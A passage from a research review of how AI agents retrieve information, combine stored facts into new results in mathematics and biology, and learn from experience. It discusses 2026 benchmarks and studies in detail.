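Those agents were answering questions from *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 830 difficult research questions and a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents. Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours checking that the collection contained the evidence for every answer. Most of the other documents are plausible distractions. Since every agent searches the same collection, an experimenter can change only the retriever and measure its effect separately from the model's.

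The table compares BM25, a standard keyword method that gives more weight to rare words, with a modern embedding model. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Model | Accuracy with keywords | Accuracy with embeddings | Searches with keywords | Searches with embeddings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 | 23.2 | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 | 25.9 | 24.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3 | 36.8 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
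| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 10.4 | 8.7 |

With the same documents, the better retriever raised GPT-5's accuracy by 14 points, more than doubled that of the three weakest models, and reduced the number of searches. Chen and colleagues' result supports MEMTIER's diagnosis that the problem is often finding the information. But it suggests that a better model helps more than MEMTIER's results did, because GPT-5 scored about twice as high as GPT-4.1 with the same embedding search. A likely reason for the difference is that Chen and colleagues' agents write their own queries and decide when to search again, while MEMTIER's model only read what the memory system retrieved. All five models date from 2025 and are weaker than current ones, which may have less to gain from a better retriever.

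Retrievers themselves can also improve, but this partly depends on human input. In *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval*, Fu and Zhan (2026) trained small retrievers on between 5,000 and 320,000 examples, each pairing a query with a suitable passage. Each doubling of the examples cut the retriever's error measure by about 14 per cent. These examples usually come from human annotators or records of what users clicked on, and Fu and Zhan note that good ones are scarce.

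### Adding documents that contain no answers

A growing archive also collects a lot of irrelevant material. Several teams have measured the harm by keeping the BrowseComp-Plus evidence in place and adding unrelated web pages. In *Dr-DCI* (2026), the agent uses an index to find promising documents, then searches within them. Its score fell from 80 to 70 out of 100 when the collection grew from 100,000 to 10 million documents. That is a modest drop for a hundredfold increase, but the extra documents did not improve the results.

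Two other papers report conflicting results for RISE-BM25, which works in a similar way. *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (2026) reports that its accuracy with one model rose from 77 to 81 per cent when the collection grew from 100,000 to a million documents. The paper suggests that the new pages may have improved the word statistics used in the keyword search, or that some of them were relevant after all. In *A New Role for Relevance* (2026), RISE-BM25 fell from 77 to 69 per cent after the same tenfold increase, made with long educational articles. The added articles may explain some of the difference, since long texts produce more accidental matches. Chance may also explain some of it, since a score near 75 per cent on a 100-question test has a standard error of about 4 points.

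The method of search has a clearer effect than the amount of irrelevant text. *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* also tested a small model that searched all the files directly. With a million documents, its accuracy dropped from 71 to 60 per cent, and it ran out of time on 33 questions, up from 7.

### An experiment that would settle the question

Each of these studies lacks something needed to test the optimistic view. Shao and colleagues and Singh and colleagues added useful documents but tested weak models with one search per question. The later studies used capable agents but added documents that weren't meant to help. A decisive experiment would give a current frontier model long tasks and vary the store, while keeping the model, search tools, time limit and number of attempts the same, following Qiu's rule for comparing budgets.

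A suitable task would be closing a company's accounts for a month, graded against an auditor's corrected version. The smallest store might hold that month's invoices, and larger ones would add a year of contracts, then ten years of email, then general business and legal texts. Each store would contain all the smaller ones, as in Singh and colleagues' design. A parallel series would add the same amount of irrelevant text instead, to measure how much size alone harms results. In another version, the experimenter would give the agent the documents it needs, as Sidik and Rokach did, to separate failures to find documents from failures to use them.

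Researchers already have a large enough collection for a simpler trial. *CORE* (2026) uses a set of BrowseComp-Plus questions adapted to a separate web collection of 553 million documents, and people helped check that the collection supports every step of each answer. But these questions have short answers, so someone would have to write longer tasks. The trial would also need more than 100 tasks. About 1,000 would reduce the standard error to 1.4 points.

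If the agent's accuracy kept rising with each larger store while it asked the accountant for fewer facts, that would be good evidence that a growing archive can replace human information. If accuracy levelled off early but jumped when the experimenter gave the agent the right documents, the company should spend its money on search. If accuracy stayed low even with those documents, the company would need a better model, or the missing facts might never have been written down.

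## Whether systems can combine stored knowledge into new conclusions

A store can contain all the facts needed for an answer but not the answer itself. In Kim and colleagues' example, none of the chunks contained the 25 per cent rise in revenue, and the model had to work it out from two of them. A single search found both chunks because they resembled the question. Other answers depend on documents that don't resemble the question, or on facts that nobody has thought to consider together.

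### A question that needs two documents

Suppose the owner asks the accounting agent how much notice she must give the firm that cleans the warehouse. An email from March says that Lindqvist has taken over the warehouse cleaning. A separate letter says that either side can end the agreement with Lindqvist on 90 days' notice, but it doesn't mention cleaning or the warehouse.

A similarity search for the owner's question will probably find the email. It will probably miss the letter, because every other supplier's notice terms match the question just as well. Only the name Lindqvist makes the letter relevant, and that name is in the email, not in the question.

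An agent that can search again solves this problem easily. It reads the email, searches for "Lindqvist notice period" and finds the letter. With both documents in its context, it can answer that she must give 90 days' notice.

Repeated search can still go wrong at the first step. If the agent finds an old email naming the previous cleaners, it may look up their terms and confidently give the wrong answer.

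### The chance of finding every document

A small error rate in search matters much more when an answer needs several documents. If a system finds each needed document with probability *p*, and the finds are independent, it finds all *k* of them with probability *p*ᵏ. For five documents and *p* = 0.9, that is

0.9⁵ = 0.59

so the agent lacks at least one document 41 per cent of the time. The table gives the chance of a complete set, in per cent.

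| Chance of finding each document | Two needed | Five needed | Ten needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 85 | 72 | 44 | 20 |
| 90 | 81 | 59 | 35 |
| 95 | 90 | 77 | 60 |
| 99 | 98 | 95 | 90 |

If irrelevant material in a growing archive cuts the chance of retrieving each needed document from 90 to 85 per cent, the chance of retrieving everything falls by 5 percentage points for a question that needs one document and by about 15 for a question that needs five. Enlarging an archive could therefore improve the retrieval of single facts but make complete sets of facts harder to retrieve.

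A second, independent try at each missing document would raise *p* from 0.9 to 0.99 and the chance of finding all five to 95 per cent. But the same query usually returns the same documents, so the agent has to search differently. It also has to detect that a document is missing.

In real searches, the chances of finding each document are rarely independent. If all five documents are in one badly scanned folder, the system will tend to find all of them or none, so the chance of a complete set is higher than 59 per cent. But in a chain like the Lindqvist example, one miss can prevent the agent from finding any later document.

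### Joining two facts held in the weights

A model can recall facts stored in its weights without a search, but it may still fail to combine them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) gives the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" A model can write out that the performer is John Lennon and then that his spouse is Yoko Ono. Models fail much more often when they have to answer without writing out the steps. Even when such an answer is correct, it is weak evidence that the model combined the two facts, because it may have seen all three names together in its training text.

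To rule this out, Balesni and colleagues invented pairs of facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They trained four models, including GPT-4o, on 693 such pairs. For 450 pairs, the training also included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", so that the models could learn to join facts. They then tested the models on the combined questions for the other 243 pairs.

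The models recalled the individual facts perfectly. On questions that combined those facts, they generally did well when they could write out the steps, but no better than chance when they could not.

Where a model stores facts may explain part of this failure, but not all of it. A model processes text through its layers in a fixed order, so it can use the first fact to look up the second only if the first is in an earlier layer. If facts ended up in random layers, the order would be right about half the time, and accuracy should have been near 50 per cent. One model also still failed when Balesni and colleagues forced it to store the facts in the right order.

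Models did succeed when both invented facts were in the same training document or the same prompt, and often when one of the facts came from their original training. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. The failure depended on how the models had learned the facts. Results on real-world questions suggested that it may become less common in larger models.

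These results are encouraging for retrieval, which puts the facts into one prompt, where the models could join them. Agents can also usually write out their reasoning. But the combined question already specifies which facts to join, so the models did not have to identify Russ and Hay as worth considering together.

### Patel's question about discovery

Patel has asked why models had made so few connections among the many facts they store. One might expect a person who remembered most of the medical literature, for instance, to notice that a drug for one disease should help with another.

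One difficulty is the number of possible connections. A million documents form about 500 billion pairs, almost all of them useless. Without a question to narrow the search, a system needs some way to judge which connections are promising.

Some sceptics see a deeper problem. In Science News' *Have we entered a new age of AI-enabled scientific discovery?*, Marcus argues that people advance science by thinking unconventionally, and that discoveries as large as continental drift take imagination. Patel's question is about a less demanding task, since joining two published findings doesn't require a discovery on that scale.

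In using later events to answer his question, it helps to distinguish three things a system may have done: retrieved a known result, combined known results into a conclusion that nobody had drawn, or produced a new idea. Companies have sometimes announced a retrieved result as if it were a new idea.

### Solutions that were already in the literature

Paul Erdős posed hundreds of mathematical problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom called this "a dramatic misinterpretation". He had marked the problems as open because he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers he missed.

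Erdős had posed these problems and other mathematicians had published the solutions, so Bloom corrected the claim. Finding the solutions was useful retrieval, since papers on the same problem may use different terms, but it didn't answer Patel's question.

### Open problems under a fixed budget

By the summer of 2026, AI companies were announcing solutions to problems that really had been open. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) warns that most such public evidence is weak, because "successes are announced and failures are not". Companies also often leave out how many attempts they made, what the attempts cost, how much people helped and how much of the solution was already in the literature.

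Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, designed a test to address these gaps. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that Bloom chose 68 problems he considered important and difficult, all unsolved in August 2026. Each model had one attempt at each problem, without human help, and could spend at most $300 and three days on it. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

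A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. The other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Further attempts with Astra, many with larger budgets, brought its total to five. All the attempts together, including the original test, cost more than $220,000.

Retrieval can't easily explain these solutions. Bloom had once overlooked published answers, but this time he chose mostly problems that mathematicians had studied closely for decades. Astra also solved one problem four times using three different arguments, which would be odd if it were copying a single source.

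One of the five was the 1962 Erdős–Sós conjecture about graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between some of them. A tree is a connected graph with no loops. The conjecture states that a graph with *n* vertices and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 edges contains every tree with *k* vertices. With ten vertices and *k* = 3, the limit is five edges. Five edges can join ten vertices in separate pairs, but a sixth must share a vertex with one of them, which creates a path through three vertices, the only tree of that size.

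Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, summarise Astra's proof, which counts one thing in two ways. List the vertices in any order, and count each position *j* where an edge joins the first vertex to the *j*th. A graph with *m* edges gives 2*m*(*n* − 1)! such cases over all possible orders, because either end of an edge can come first and the remaining positions can vary freely. For any tree *T* with *k* vertices, a step-by-step argument then shows that

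2*m*(*n* − 1)! ≤ *C*(*T*) + (*k* − 2)*n*!

where *C*(*T*) counts the cases in which the first *j* vertices contain a copy of *T* that starts from the first vertex. If the graph contains no copy of *T*, then *C*(*T*) = 0 and *m* can be at most (*k* − 2)*n*/2. A graph with more edges must therefore contain *T*.

Counting the same thing in two ways is a standard technique, but nobody had published this use of it. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from repackaged work. The proof goes beyond retrieval, but it is partly a matter of judgement whether it combines known ideas or adds a new one.

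### What the library of papers contributed

All five models in the Erdős test could search the same 476,000 mathematics papers, so access to the papers can't explain why only Astra succeeded. An earlier study, *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026), tested three models on 100 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, with and without the papers. Neither access to the papers nor a more elaborate agent with persistent memory raised the number solved, but with each tenfold increase in spending, the models solved roughly ten more conjectures in every hundred.

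This result is evidence that a larger store is not enough, but it has several other possible explanations. With 100 conjectures, the standard error is about five points, so the test could miss a small benefit. The models had probably already been trained on many of the papers. Most of the conjectures had also received little attention, so there may have been few relevant papers to find.

Lean may also reduce the value of a library. A mathematician can cite a theorem from a paper, but a Lean proof can use that theorem only if someone has already written it in Lean or the model does so itself. One 18-page proof of an Erdős problem grew to 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that the Lean library lacked.

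People or models also have to translate each conjecture into Lean correctly. One conjecture in Adamczewski's test was that a sequence matches another in a published figure. The Lean version defined the second sequence as a copy of the first, so the proof was trivial. The proof passed the computer check without anyone comparing the sequence with the figure.

The progress from GPT-5's literature search to Astra's proofs doesn't show how much retrieval contributed, because OpenAI changed the model in between. New training may have given Astra more mathematical knowledge, more skill in combining it, or both. A stronger model may also make better use of the same papers, which is why Adamczewski and Bloom kept the papers available even though access to them had made no difference before. Running Astra on the same problems with and without the papers would measure how much they help that model.

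### OpenAI's mathematics results

First Proof, a project that Tao describes, tested four AI systems on ten problems contributed by working mathematicians. The mathematicians had already solved the problems but had never posted the solutions online or given them to the systems. Expert referees accepted a solution from at least one system for seven of the ten problems.

Outsiders know less about how companies get their results. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results that the company said solved, or made substantial progress on, long-standing open problems. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. This weakens OpenAI's claim to originality, but it also suggests that the model applied recent ideas to old problems, which is close to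 the kind of connection Patel asked about.

A much larger release followed on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, from an unreleased model it had given about 4,000 problems. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, most of the manuscripts came from one fixed procedure, which makes it less likely that people guided the model through each problem. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that OpenAI did not publish its prompts, so outsiders can't check what help they contained.

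OpenAI checked many of the proofs in Lean, but a representative said the company released about half of the results without full verification, Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports. The next day the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

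Despite these errors, a substantial part of the release appears sound. As of 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of Bloom's 68 problems as solved, many of them by OpenAI's release. It is therefore no longer rare for systems to connect known ideas, and perhaps to produce some new ones, in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. Patel's question is still open for fields without such a check.

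People still have to understand the results before they can build on them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague found one of the papers unintelligible. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their test measures how well a model solves problems, not how well it finds them, and finding the right question is often the harder part of research.

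### The dispute over an enzyme system

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The company's scientists had told Claude to search a DNA database for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. About 950 agents searched for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for the enzyme and picked 20 for closer study.

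One agent noticed short, repeating pieces of DNA beside the gene for one of these enzymes and the gene for an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Anthropic acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme, so it claims only the pattern beside the enzyme's gene as new. According to Anthropic, the agents combined stored data into a finding that nobody had published.

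Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that this was new. He told The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that his team had studied the system for four years and shared key unpublished findings with Claude while working with it. He worries that Anthropic used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his work.

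If Mestre found the same pattern independently, the pattern is more likely to be real, but Anthropic's claim to have found it first is weaker. Neither account establishes the enzyme system's function, which remains unknown according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. The article also reports that other scientists had not yet reviewed the results. Anthropic's scientists ran the laboratory experiments.

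The external store mattered more here than in the mathematics tests because the agents were looking for patterns in the DNA records themselves. An outside group could repeat the search with a model trained before Mestre first shared his findings. If that model found the pattern, it could not have learned it from him, but a failure might only mean that an older model is worse at this kind of work.

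## Whether agents improve from their own experience

An agent can prove a new theorem without getting better at proving the next one. Memento and U-Mem learn from earlier tasks, but they rely on known correct answers, which an accounting agent rarely has. Such an agent could stop needing the accountant's corrections only if it learned enough from the work itself. Several groups published tests of this kind of learning in 2026.

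### Why recall is not learning

Many tests of an agent's memory check whether it can find something in its history. In LoCoMo and LongMemEval, for example, a system answers questions about long conversations. The accounting agent could answer such questions perfectly by reporting what the accountant told it about the delivery van in October, but still not apply the lesson in March and book a forklift as a repair.

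Testing an agent on the work itself can make it seem to have learned from experience when it hasn't. The agent might record a forklift correctly in the accounts because its model was already good at accounting, not because its memory helped. To detect learning, an experimenter has to compare the agent with an identical copy that has no memory of earlier work.

The tasks must also have something in common, or even a perfect learner would gain nothing from doing them in order. Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) object in *AGENTCL* that recent tests of learning agents often string tasks together with little analysis of how they relate.

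### Measuring gain

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, run each agent twice on the same problems. In the stateful run, it keeps whatever it gathered from earlier problems. In the stateless run, it starts every problem from scratch. The gain on problem *t* is the difference in reward, or score:

*g*ₜ = *r*ₜ(stateful) − *r*ₜ(stateless)

A hard problem lowers both scores, so its difficulty largely cancels out. But an agent that already scores 0.90 out of 1 without any history can gain at most 0.10. To compare agents fairly, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the room left for improvement:

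normalised gain = (*r*(stateful) − *r*(stateless)) / (*r*(max) − *r*(stateless))

If an agent averages 0.55 with its history and 0.40 without it, and the maximum is 1.0, the result is

(0.55 − 0.40) / (1.0 − 0.40) = 0.25

so experience gave it 25 per cent of the improvement that was still possible. The value is negative if the agent does worse with its history.

An agent that scores 0.80 in both runs has a gain of zero, although it does better work than the one in the example. A company that needs an agent for a single week should look at the score, while one that wants to know whether the agent will need less correction after a year should look at the gain.

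### Six tasks with a hidden structure

*Continual Learning Bench*, published in June 2026, has six tasks, each a sequence of 12 to 120 problems. The problems in a sequence share a structure that the agent isn't told about. In the poker task, one opponent calls every bet and never bluffs, so an agent that notices this can bet more on good hands. Conditions also change during a sequence, such as when the agent faces a different poker opponent. Asawa and colleagues built the tasks so that a model could not know the structure from its training, and two or three specialists reviewed each task.

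Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context window had the highest average gain, 25.4 per cent. Its results varied greatly across the six tasks, and the table applies the formula to each one.

| Task | Score without history | Score with history | Maximum | Gain (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Forecasting furniture sales | 0.43 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 71 |
| Answering questions about a database | 0.16 | 0.38 | 1.0 | 25 |
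| Mapping radio channels | 0.22 | 0.41 | 1.0 | 24 |
| Fixing bugs in two code projects | 0.37 | 0.51 | 1.0 | 23 |
| Estimating survival from medical studies | 0.029 | 0.038 | 0.162 | 7 |
| Playing poker | 2.64 | 2.83 | 9.49 | 3 |

Sales forecasting accounts for almost half of the total gain, and the other five tasks have an average gain of 16 per cent. Even a gain of about 25 per cent doesn't always mean the agent learned a skill. In the radio task, transmitters fall silent for long periods, and an agent can improve a lot just by remembering which ones it has heard before.

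Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than systems built to manage memory, but their evidence is mixed. With GPT-5.4, the full history gave a gain of 20.1 per cent, and Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, gave 20.2. With the same model, ACE, which updates a playbook after each problem, reached only 8.6 per cent, and a notepad that the model rewrites as it works reached 7.8. Asawa and colleagues didn't try Mem0 or ACE with Sonnet 4.6, so the top of the ranking compares different models as well as different kinds of memory.

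The ranking of the top systems is also uncertain. Claude Code reached 23.9 per cent with the same Sonnet model, and its margin of error (5.7 points) overlaps with that of the full history (3.6 points). The true uncertainty is larger, because Asawa and colleagues ran each stateful system five times but each stateless one only once.

Notes sometimes made results much worse. Sonnet 4.6 won an average of 2.64 big blinds (forced opening bets) per poker hand without any history, but only 0.96 with its notepad. On sales forecasting, however, the same notepad gave the best result of all.

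The test favours the full history in two ways. The sequences are short, whereas months of real work would outgrow the context window. Asawa and colleagues also tested no method that changes a model's weights, so their results don't settle the dispute over whether models should learn that way. The newest model they tested dates from April 2026, before Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Still, a quarter of the possible improvement fell far short of the "satisfying" solution that Sholto Douglas had forecast for that year.

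### When the database changes

The database task shows how learning something true can make an agent perform worse. The agent answers 40 questions about a collection of Amazon products and their reviews, and may run up to 15 exploratory queries for each question. A correct answer scores the fraction of the 15 queries that the agent didn't use, and a wrong answer scores zero.

Asawa and colleagues made the database confusing in ways that real databases often are. Reviews of electronics are in a table called g2_reviews, where a column called vrf marks verified purchases. Prices are in whole cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. An agent that has learned this can count the verified purchases of electronics with one query and score 14/15, or 0.93. An agent new to the database might need three queries and score 0.80.

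After question 20, the database has a new column, prc_v2, which holds the current prices for electronics. The old price column is still there, so if the agent keeps using it, the query runs without an error and returns a plausible but outdated price.

According to Asawa and colleagues, frontier systems often keep early, incorrect beliefs even after being told their answers are wrong. One likely reason is that such feedback doesn't identify the mistake. The agent may have chosen the wrong column, misread the units or misunderstood the question, and it has less reason to suspect a column that has already worked twenty times. The accounting agent would face the same difficulty if the company changed its €2,000 limit for equipment and the only sign was a total that looked slightly odd.

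An agent can also revise its predictions too readily. In the sales task, one agent twice gave a single year's results more weight than what it knew about long-term demand. It first decided that it had been predicting too many sales of king-size beds in New York, so it forecast about 228 a year for the next five years. Its overall score fell from 0.945 to 0.936. It then decided that it had predicted too few, and forecast a rise from 321 beds in 2036 to 580 in 2040.

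Dedicated memory helped on the database questions, which depend mostly on looking up facts. GPT-5.4 gained 36 per cent with Mem0, compared with 24 per cent with the full history. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 did best, at 44 per cent. This fits the earlier evidence that memory stores work well for facts.

### Five assignments in a row

The *Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, uses work closer to a real job. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 occupations. Each task has five assignments, or levels, and later levels build on earlier ones.

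In one ladder, a team makes chips with an old version of a processor design. The agent first finds out which later bug fixes affect the team's chips. It uses that list to explain why one of the processor's counters gives wrong readings, then adapts the fixes to the old design and tests them. At the fourth level it prepares the evidence for a security review, and at the fifth it writes a notice for customers about faults in chips already sold.

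The *Continual Learning Exam* tested 17 combinations of model and harness on 120 tasks. The models' weights stayed frozen, but the agents could keep memories and saved procedures throughout. The exam used two sets of rules. Under the first, an agent could submit its work once per level. Under the second, an agent that failed was told which broad category of the marking scheme it had failed, and could revise and resubmit its work.

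The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 42.2 per cent of levels with a single submission and 47.7 per cent after feedback and a revision. With the revision, it completed all five levels in 23.3 per cent of tasks. Across the 17 systems, feedback and one revision added a median of 5.3 percentage points. Some gained far more, such as Claude Sonnet 5, which rose from 27.0 to 40.2 per cent.

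### What locked levels do to the scores

An agent must pass each level to unlock the next, and levels it never reaches count as failures. This lowers the scores a great deal. Suppose an agent has an 80 per cent chance of passing any level it attempts. The share of all levels it can expect to pass is

(0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ + 0.8⁵) / 5 = 0.54

and it completes the whole ladder only 33 per cent of the time.

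Claude Opus 5's results show the same effect. In the run with feedback, it attempted 378 of the 600 levels and passed 286, which is 76 per cent of those it attempted and 48 per cent of the total. The 76 per cent probably overstates its ability, because it reached later levels only in tasks that already suited it. If every level were open, its pass rate could be anywhere between 48 and 76 per cent, but the results can't show where because the other 222 levels stayed locked.

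A submission must also satisfy every item on a checklist, which averages 19 items at the first level and 37 at the fifth. If an agent gets each item right 97 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it passes a 19-item checklist 56 per cent of the time and a 37-item one 32 per cent. Scores would therefore fall from the first level to the fifth even for an agent that learned steadily.

Locked levels also make the 5.3-point gain harder to interpret. If a revision lets the agent pass a first level it had failed, the agent gets a chance at four more, so a single hint can add several levels to the total.

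### Whether the exam isolates memory

The two sets of rules differ in feedback and in the number of attempts, but agents keep their memories under both, so the difference in scores can't show what memory contributed. The *Continual Learning Exam* describes the missing comparison, in which the same agents would run with their memories reset before each task and everything else unchanged.

Even that would isolate only what agents carry from one task to another. Within a ladder, the files and application records from earlier levels stay available, so an agent with no memory of its own could open the list of bug fixes it produced at the first level and continue from there.

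The same six models passed an average of 28.2 per cent of levels with the Hermes-Agent harness and 16.8 per cent with OpenClaw. Better memory may explain part of this difference, but a harness also runs the agent's actions and controls what goes into its context, so Hermes-Agent may have helped in ways unrelated to learning.

### Five tiers of learning autonomy

An agent can learn from experience even when people control nearly everything about how it learns. The exam's developers rank learning agents in five tiers by how much the agents decide for themselves. Each tier includes the abilities of the tiers below it.

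| Tier | What the agent decides | What people decide |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about how it learns | What it saves, when it updates and how it reuses what it saved |
| 2 | What to learn from its work, and when to check or revise it | The goals and the type of work |
| 3 | How to adapt its learning to an unfamiliar field | The goals |
| 4 | How to investigate a research problem and check the findings | The problem |
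| 5 | Which research problems to pursue | None of these things |

At tier 1, the accounting agent might follow a developer's rule to save every correction the accountant makes. At tier 2, the agent would decide for itself to turn the correction about the van into a general rule, and would drop the rule if it later caused errors. At tier 3, it could move to payroll and work out how to learn that job without a new procedure from the developer.

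The *Continual Learning Exam* places current products such as Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, at tier 1 with early signs of tier 2. This is a judgement about how the products work, not an exam result. The tiers rank systems by who controls the learning, not by how well they learn. A tier 2 agent decides how to use a reviewer's comments, but it might still depend entirely on the reviewer to spot its mistakes.

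### A head start that fades

Experience may help an agent reach the same result sooner, which a final score would not show. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured speed as well as quality. Five agents worked through sequences of three to five related machine learning problems, such as forecasting traffic on different road networks. One copy of each agent kept its session and files between problems, and another started afresh each time. Both had 30 minutes per problem.

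Qin and colleagues tracked the best score each copy had reached so far, then averaged it over the 30 minutes. Suppose the experienced copy reaches 0.8 after 5 minutes and never improves on it. Its average is 0.8 × 25/30 = 0.67. If the fresh copy takes 15 minutes to reach 0.8, its average is 0.40. The experienced copy leads by 0.27 on this measure, although both finish with the same best score.

After a quarter of the time, agents with experience led copies of themselves without it by an average of 24.0 points. By the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents were still doing better with experience. Most of the advantage came from getting started faster. Kimi K3, for instance, produced its first working solution 9.2 minutes sooner when it had its history. When Qin and colleagues removed the effects of an earlier and better first solution, no agent kept an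 advantage, so experience didn't generally make the agents better at improving their work.

Only Sonnet 4.6 produced clearly better final work with its history, scoring 7.6 points higher than its fresh copy. The other four finished within a point of their fresh copies, and the two strongest models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, did very slightly worse. Strong models may have less to gain because they solve such problems well without help. A faster start saves a company time and computing costs, but the accountant still has just as much to correct if the finished accounts contain as many errors as before.

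Most of these figures come from a single pair of runs. Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison three times only for GPT-5.6-Sol, and its gain on the speed measure varied by as much as 7.1 points, more than its average gain of 6.1. The agreement among the five agents is more convincing than any one figure, because if experience had no effect on speed, all five would improve by chance only about 3 per cent of the time.

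Thirty minutes is also short for research. GPT-5.6-Sol repeated one set of problems with limits of 15, 30 and 60 minutes, and its gain in final quality shrank as the limit rose. That would make sense if a fresh agent can rediscover everything useful in time. A lesson that took months to learn could stay useful for much longer. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), memory helped research agents when it preserved information that a fresh agent would struggle to recover in the time remaining. Longer sequences of tasks may help too. *ContinualSkillBench* has 100 linked subtasks in each of five fields, and working through them in order generally improved results, though the size of the improvement varied widely between models and fields.

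### Relevant and irrelevant lessons

An agent that keeps its whole session has its old code, notes and recent practice with the tools, along with any lessons it learned. To find out what the lessons themselves contributed, Qin and colleagues gave fresh agents only short written cards about earlier experiments. One group got cards from related problems on energy data, another got cards from an unrelated set of problems, and a third got none.

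The related cards gave three of four agents better first solutions than the unrelated cards did, but slowed the same three down afterwards. The fourth, Sonnet 4.6, showed the opposite pattern. For Sonnet and GPT-5.4, unrelated cards improved the final result over no cards about as much as related ones did. The cards may have helped by encouraging agents to work more carefully, whatever the cards were about. Very specific cards could also mislead agents, and in one case they kept Sonnet using a weaker type of forecasting model.

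Qin and colleagues used only one sequence of problems for this experiment, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. Still, the experiment shows why a stateful agent's higher score doesn't prove that it learned the right lesson. Shu and colleagues address the same problem with AgentCL, which uses controlled sequences of tasks in coding, research and language reasoning to test whether an agent can combine what it learned in separate tasks.

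### Agents trained for long sessions

Keeping everything from earlier tasks can also make an agent less reliable. In *No Reset*, as described by Voss (2026) in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, Romain Froger and colleagues turned two collections of separate tasks, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, into continuous sessions in which the conversation, files and past errors carry over. Agents that did well on single tasks became noticeably less reliable as this history built up.

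Froger and colleagues propose sequential reinforcement learning as a remedy. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an agent for one task at a time, so nothing penalises it for mistakes that cause problems in later tasks. Sequential training rewards it over a series of tasks. If the accounting agent mislabels a supplier in January and this causes three errors in February, the training can link those errors to the mislabelling. Voss reports that agents trained this way became more reliable and that the improvement carried over to types of task they hadn't trained on.

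Voss gives no figures for either result, so the size of the effect is unclear. The training also happens before the agent starts work. It may produce an agent that uses its history better, but developers still choose the training tasks and rewards, and the agent's weights don't change while it works.

### What would count as replacing correction

In several of these tests, much of the feedback still came from people. A specialist wrote the 40 database questions, and professionals wrote the 16,125 checklist items behind the feedback in the *Continual Learning Exam*. Writing the corrections in advance makes them easy to reuse, but it still requires a person who knows what is right.

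Other feedback came from events, such as the new sales figures in the sales task, which show how customers behaved and which a real shop would collect anyway. Sonnet 4.6 gained 71 per cent from its history in that task, but only 7 per cent on the medical studies, where agents never learned their scores. Clear results aren't always enough. Poker players see who won each hand, yet Sonnet gained just 3 per cent in the poker task.

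An agent can also learn from records of how people and software do things. *Decision Context* (2026) used 71 scenarios to test whether agents later followed practices they had been given a chance to learn. Some practices appeared only in records of tool use, so memory systems that learned from human corrections alone couldn't pick them up. When a model analysed the tool records, the agent followed those practices 78 per cent of the time, and an improved version reached 90 per cent. But an agent can follow a practice without judging whether it is right, so if the records show vans wrongly booked as repairs, it will learn to book them that way too.

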